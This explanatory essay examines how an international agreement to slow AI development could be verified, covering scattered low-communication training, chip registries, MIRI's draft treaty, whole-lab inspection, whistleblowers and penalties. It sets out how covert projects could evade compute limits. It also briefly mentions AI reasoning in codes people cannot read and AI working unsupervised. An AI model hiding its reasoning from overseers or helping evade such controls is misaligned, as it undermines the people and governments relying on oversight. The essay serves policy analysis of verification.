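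A small site also can't hold a very large model. Developers get the most from a given amount of compute when they increase model size and data together. An operator limited to a small model has to train it on more and more text, and it learns less from each addition. In the 10²⁶ case, the model would get about 50 times as much text as is optimal. Some excess is normal because a smaller model is cheaper to run, so Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh when the imbalance is modest, but this imbalance is large.

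At Rahman's prices, $3.8 billion buys roughly 75,000 H100s. In one data centre, these chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days. The study allows the scattered project up to two years because it assumes that an agreement has slowed everyone else down. Inspectors would have much more time to find a project that takes two years.

The exact figures for the largest runs are unreliable. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The study also assumes that the operator has tens of trillions of tokens of good text, more than anyone has collected from the open web. However, the one large test since then, Covenant-72B, went better than Rahman had predicted. Rahman had assumed that operators could compress updates 16-fold, and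 raised this to 150-fold after the test. Developers have already come close to 10²⁴ FLOP with scattered training, so the claim that it can exceed that level is much less speculative than the claim about 10²⁶.

A government might not need such small sites. Satellites may miss a hidden site of 10,000 H100s, and splitting a run among larger sites wastes much less compute. The rule of thumb from the DiLoCo experiments implies that dividing a run among 50 sites would roughly double the compute it needs. A covert project with 500,000 chips at 50 sites would then need about four months for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with two months in a single building. This estimate extrapolates roughly from results with eight sites, but it suggests that scattering chips would slow a well-supplied state without stopping it.

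### Does the need for more chips help inspectors?

Low-communication training reduces the data that chips exchange but not the number of calculations, and since some of the work is wasted, a scattered project needs more chips than a concentrated one. Rahman estimates that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP over a 100-megabit connection costs about three times as much as in one data centre. A registry that covers most of the world's chips therefore hinders a scattered project more, since the project has to obtain more unregistered chips.

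Kryś and colleagues conclude for similar reasons that export controls will remain relevant for the foreseeable future. Companies with vast numbers of chips can adopt any improvement that decentralised developers discover, and the fast memory in the best chips makes them too expensive for most people. As with better algorithms, this argument is less reassuring under an agreement that holds the leaders back.

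In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) reach a similar conclusion about lawful projects. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation and the United States about 1.4 million. Distributed training wouldn't narrow that gap, but it could combine many clusters, each too small for leading models, into one usable resource. An agreement would then have to treat more governments as possible defectors, including some that have plenty of chips but no very large data centre.

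Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
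| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, but none of the measures scores high against a state. Monitoring internet traffic scores lowest because most traffic is encrypted and training on scattered chips no longer requires unusual amounts of it.

MIRI added the memory limit because its draft originally defined a cluster only by its speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the speed limit and still hold a large model. The definition now covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An operator staying under the memory limit would have to train a smaller model or split it between sites, and both waste compute.

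According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model. Rahman's later paper puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, from $31 million to about $46 million. Neither increase would deter a government. More importantly, the operator would need to equip, maintain and keep secret about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

Every site also needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 18%. With 200 people, it is 87%. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report chip smuggling, and Rahman proposes similar rewards for reporting secret training runs.

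The calculation is too optimistic for a state project, because a government can choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks. A technician may also know only that a room contains servers. A reward offered in Washington is hard to claim from inside another country's secret programme, which is why Rahman gives whistleblowing a low rating against states.

### Why chips already sold matter more

When training required fast links between chips, inspectors could miss small lots without much risk, because a hundred chips in one town and a hundred in another were useless for training a leading model. If an operator can combine such lots, each one that inspectors miss adds to what a covert project could do.

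Older chips also stay useful for longer. An ordinary run uses identical chips, because the slowest chip delays all the others. In the experiments that Douillard describes, Google tried to get more use out of old hardware by combining two generations of its chips, which ran at different speeds. The resulting models were as good as those trained on a single type. A defector with a mix of smuggled and leftover chips would benefit in the same way. Rahman warns that an operator could also use unregistered old chips to push a run on registered ones above a threshold without the authorities noticing.

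The most promising technical controls would apply only to new chips. Manufacturers could build chips that report their location, stop working unless the authorities renew a licence, or exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. The last feature would directly obstruct training across scattered chips. Most chips now in use have none of these features, and manufacturers can add them later only if the chips already have suitable built-in software. Chips that can't be updated will remain outside these controls for as long as they work.

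The sceptic in the 2024 thread was right that control over chip factories does nothing about the chips countries already own, even if federated learning was the wrong name for the technique. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about a million H100-equivalents to remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search of the records. That is more than ten times the roughly 75,000 in Rahman's most expensive case, though the missing chips have many owners and no single government could collect them all.

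MIRI relies mainly on gathering existing chips at the start of an agreement, so that few are left to scatter. This task grows the longer governments wait. Until manufacturers add the new controls, each chip they sell without a record of its owner adds to the number that inspectors will have to find.

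## What would have to be added to compute controls?

Even if inspectors found every chip, scientists could keep looking for methods that need fewer of them. A government could also train a forbidden model in a declared data centre under a false description, or break the agreement openly. Various proposals would therefore restrict research, put foreign inspectors inside AI companies, protect people who report violations and settle in advance how the other parties would respond.

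### Restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research because better methods keep reducing the compute a defector needs. Gradual progress would give inspectors some warning, but a sudden advance might not. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

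The draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip efficiency is on the list because a hidden data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be harder to find. An international body would decide which research on the list governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

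These rules could slow further progress on training across scattered sites, but a covert project could still use the methods that developers have already published.

Regulators would also struggle to tell forbidden research from ordinary product development. One reader of *AI 2040* imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the AI smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The American regulator must decide how to respond while handling many other complaints. The reader was criticising Plan A, but MIRI's rules would raise the same problem.

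American law offers a precedent for keeping research secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. Nobody knows whether this rule would survive a challenge on free-speech grounds. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Such rules would be harder to enforce for AI because so many people already know the field. Researchers might accept some limits voluntarily, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

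### Publishing research or keeping it secret

Plan A would also slow the search for better algorithms, but it would make nearly all research public. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gave buying time as its first principle and "total research transparency" as its second. Everyone could see the leading developers' code, experiments and methods. The models and much of the training data would stay inside secure data centres.

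The *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, treats bad regulation as a greater concern than covert projects. If research stayed secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies that officials were trying to regulate. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recently had to rely partly on written answers from AI companies, which could remove sensitive material before METR published them. A METR staff member writes in the blog Planned Obsolescence that a friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

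Publication would also reduce the reward for finding a better algorithm, since competitors could copy it immediately, though one reader objected that being first would still be an advantage. A company might now study AI that reasons in codes people cannot read because it fears that a competitor is doing the same. If all research were public, the company could check whether the competitor was. Cheating on declared chips would become harder, because a company that disguised an illegal training run could not predict how outsiders would analyse its records.

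The drawbacks are large. As Planned Obsolescence acknowledges, companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Covert projects would also benefit. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements. The last column converts these estimates into efficiency gains, assuming the percentages apply on a logarithmic scale.

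| Arrangement | What outsiders learn | Share that leaks | What a covert project gains from a 100-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and methods | 67% | 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved | 47% | 9-fold |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers may not leave the site | 14% | 2-fold |

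On these figures, publishing everything would make a covert project about two and a half times as efficient as filtered transparency would. This is a serious drawback, but smaller than one might expect, because some progress consists of huge datasets that would stay private even under total transparency, and much would leak under filtered transparency through what researchers remember. The estimates come from people who say they are not security experts, so the figures could be far off. Governments also could not undo full publication, because nobody can make a published algorithm secret again.

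A critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict publication instead. Only researchers with a security clearance would have access to advanced AI research, and sharing it with anyone else would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would always be present in each other's laboratories. The critic noted that the United States has restricted information about military radar since the Second World War. The critic also argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing ideas freely, so stopping them would slow the whole field, and considered this the main benefit.

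Shared secrecy could keep a dangerous algorithm from terrorists, companies and smaller states. But another participant replied that both governments would have the algorithm, and either could use it in a covert project with more compute than outsiders could gather.

This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it isn't a reason to publish, since both governments could use a published algorithm too. The critic thought it would be better if only Washington and Beijing had such an algorithm, but still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. Neither government can misuse an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* also relies mainly on slowing the development of new algorithms, on the grounds that keeping them secret would be incredibly difficult.

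### Using scarce chips to slow research

A proposal called "Plan A*" would severely restrict the supply of compute in the hope of gaining 15 to 30 years. It comes from a commenter who appears to be on the staff of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the LessWrong forum, and to have worked on the *AI 2040* scenario for many months. The plan is attractive because officials would not have to judge ideas or censor scientists.

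Whether it would gain so much time depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Suppose the available chips could support superintelligence only after algorithms became a thousand times more efficient. That gain would take about six years if efficiency rose threefold a year, and three years if it rose tenfold. The shortage would have to hold the improvement to about 1.6-fold a year to stretch this to 15 years, and to about 1.3-fold a year to stretch it to 30.

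Progress would therefore have to be two to ten times slower. That is plausible if the biggest advances need large experiments, as the University of Chicago team concluded, but less so if half of recent innovations needed no more than eight H100s, as Barnett found. Plan A* would also keep many of Plan A's other measures, so even its proponent isn't suggesting that governments rely on compute controls alone.

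### Inspectors inside AI companies

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments could monitor research with existing technology. The United States and China could send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have access to offices and data centres, and could read but not change staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information. Choussat and Khoja say that most companies even record what employees type and see on their screens.

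The proposed "whole-lab inspection" would cover several activities that a training-compute threshold misses. To stop AI systems from designing their own successors, inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most compute involve forbidden research. They could limit how long AI systems may work without supervision. They could also test a model before and after post-training, and forbid its release if it had improved too much.

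The main drawback is the loss of trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that companies protect these secrets poorly anyway, since employees often change jobs and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. This is a fair description of companies today, but if the best methods leak so easily, a covert project will have them too.

Inspectors also cannot enter a laboratory they don't know about. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would rely on sales records, satellite images and electricity use, all of which can miss small sites. Whole-lab inspection would make cheating inside a declared company very difficult, so a defector would have more reason to use hidden chips.

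### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a hidden project, or know someone who does, could reveal what satellites miss. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who had done restricted research or now worked in related fields, and track where they worked. If several leading researchers left their jobs and nobody could say where they had gone, the officials would have reason to look for a hidden project.

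Regular interviews would be manageable if they had to cover only a few people. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing all of them every three months would mean 80 interviews per working day, which 40 interviewers could handle at two a day each. Adding the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would take another 560 interviewers. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and MIRI admits that a small group with ordinary computers might escape notice.

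The draft would also let a scientist's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect the scientist from harassment, but it could put an official from a cheating government in the room.

Whistleblowers could speak more freely abroad. The draft would forbid retaliation against anyone who reported a violation in good faith, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A 1949 US law similarly let the government admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their families. But asylum only helps people who can leave their country, and a government running a covert project would have strong reason to stop them. MIRI also considers paying whistleblowers, but notes that governments might see this as bribing their citizens.

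Whistleblowers are easier to protect in a country with independent courts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, then still a bill, in a 2026 report on managing automated AI research. The act would protect Americans who report AI-related dangers to public safety or national security.

Inspectors also need to be able to act on whistleblowers' reports. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would need to reach a consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but inspectors would still not know what was inside the site. Each country would also face at most 20 of these inspections a year unless the council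 changed the limit.

### Responding to a violation

Even likely detection does not deter a government that would lose nothing by it, so an agreement also needs penalties.

Under MIRI's draft, an accused government would first have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the government give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

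If the accused government used all five days and the council then called an inspection immediately, inspectors might wait six days to enter the site. That delay hardly matters if a covert project needs years, but it matters a great deal if a government has seized a shared project and could complete a very large training run in two weeks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

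Sanctions and a ban on chip sales work slowly. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a country could also use sabotage, for example by secretly corrupting a rival's training data or damaging its chips. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Sabotage might gain time without an open attack. But the target could mistake it for the start of a war, and corrupted training data could make a dangerous model even less predictable.

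MIRI's examples of military action include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do, and either might break a promise not to retaliate if it were attacked. The threat of force is therefore much more credible against smaller states than between the two governments that matter most to the agreement.

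Plan A would make data centres easy to attack, which could itself be dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a government afraid of losing its data centres might strike first. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side has weapons that would survive a surprise attack. Exposed data centres would not, so their owner would be under pressure to use them before they were destroyed.

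Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as more inspections or the loss of market access. Governments would be more willing to impose these because they would risk less. They would suit small breaches, such as an undeclared cluster, but would be unlikely to stop a government that thought it was weeks away from a decisive advantage.

Someone also has to decide what the evidence means. A gap in the chip records could be a clerical error or the first sign of a covert project. Algorism, a little-known group that used AI systems to help draft its essay on the subject, points out that Plan A describes several failures in which the monitoring works but officials explain away the results. The group's remedy, a code of personal conduct, seems weak. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach, as Daley recommends, would at least make it harder for officials to ignore one.

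### When better verification makes agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

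Daley thinks a similar problem could become a vicious circle in AI. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run. They would also learn how quickly a country could bring its chips into use and which sites did military work. Fearing this, the country would release less information, and the other side would be less sure that it was complying. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which would mean more intrusive inspections and more fear of spying.

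Better tools for analysing data can make this worse, because they extract more secrets from the same records even as they help inspectors find violations. A country that hands over data today has to consider what a rival might learn from it with future AI.

Daley therefore wants systems that reveal whether a country has kept a rule and as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what information has left the site. IFP describes an AI inspector that would examine sensitive records, report only whether there has been a breach, and then lose its memory of everything else. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and neither this technology nor the alternatives are mature.

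Whole-lab inspection avoids part of the problem by giving up on protecting companies' secrets. This might work for commercial laboratories, but it would be much harder to accept for military and intelligence data centres, where MIRI's draft would allow less intrusive monitoring. Lighter monitoring would make the agreement easier to sign, but those sites would then be the obvious place to cheat.

### Who would keep the lead?

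Better monitoring would not settle how the United States and China should share the benefits of an agreement. Friedman argues that Plan A appeals to China because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. But if an agreement preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back.

Mutual restraint would be hard to negotiate under current proposals in Washington, because China would have reason to doubt a government that proposed it while trying to increase its own lead. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. It recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it thinks could increase the American compute advantage from about tenfold to more than a hundredfold. With better protection of American models, the lead might grow to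 over two years. IFP argues that this would give the United States more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control important parts of the chip supply chain and would have demands too, possibly including security guarantees or exemptions. Friedman also notes that Plan A gives itself only a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

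This objection is strongest when governments care more about beating each other than about the dangers of AI. If both sides thought a race would probably end in disaster, they might accept terms they would otherwise reject. Friedman suggests starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. These would be easier to agree on, but they would restrain a covert project much less.

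### How close are governments to any of this?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to Choussat and Khoja, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the request.

The technology for doing this without intrusive inspections is far from ready. IFP reports that, by optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, and that most promising ideas have not become working prototypes. No organisation is responsible for having the tools ready when governments need them. A reliable agreement now would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

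IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to lead a consortium with industry. It also proposes research programmes at two federal agencies and a pilot data centre designed for verification. In one proposed competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips. They would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. Governments now have to rely on experts' guesses about how often cheating succeeds, and the results would give them some evidence.

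Building these tools could take a long time. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and thinks AI needs much shorter testing cycles. Teams could begin this work before governments agree on any limits.

IFP hoped the United States and China would use their AI talks in September 2026 to begin work on common safety guidelines and discuss which verification tools to use. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, the United States announced a continuing dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November, and that China described the talks simply as an AI dialogue. One government might use the incident channel to ask the other about a suspicious data centre, but sending inspectors there would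 require a much more ambitious agreement.
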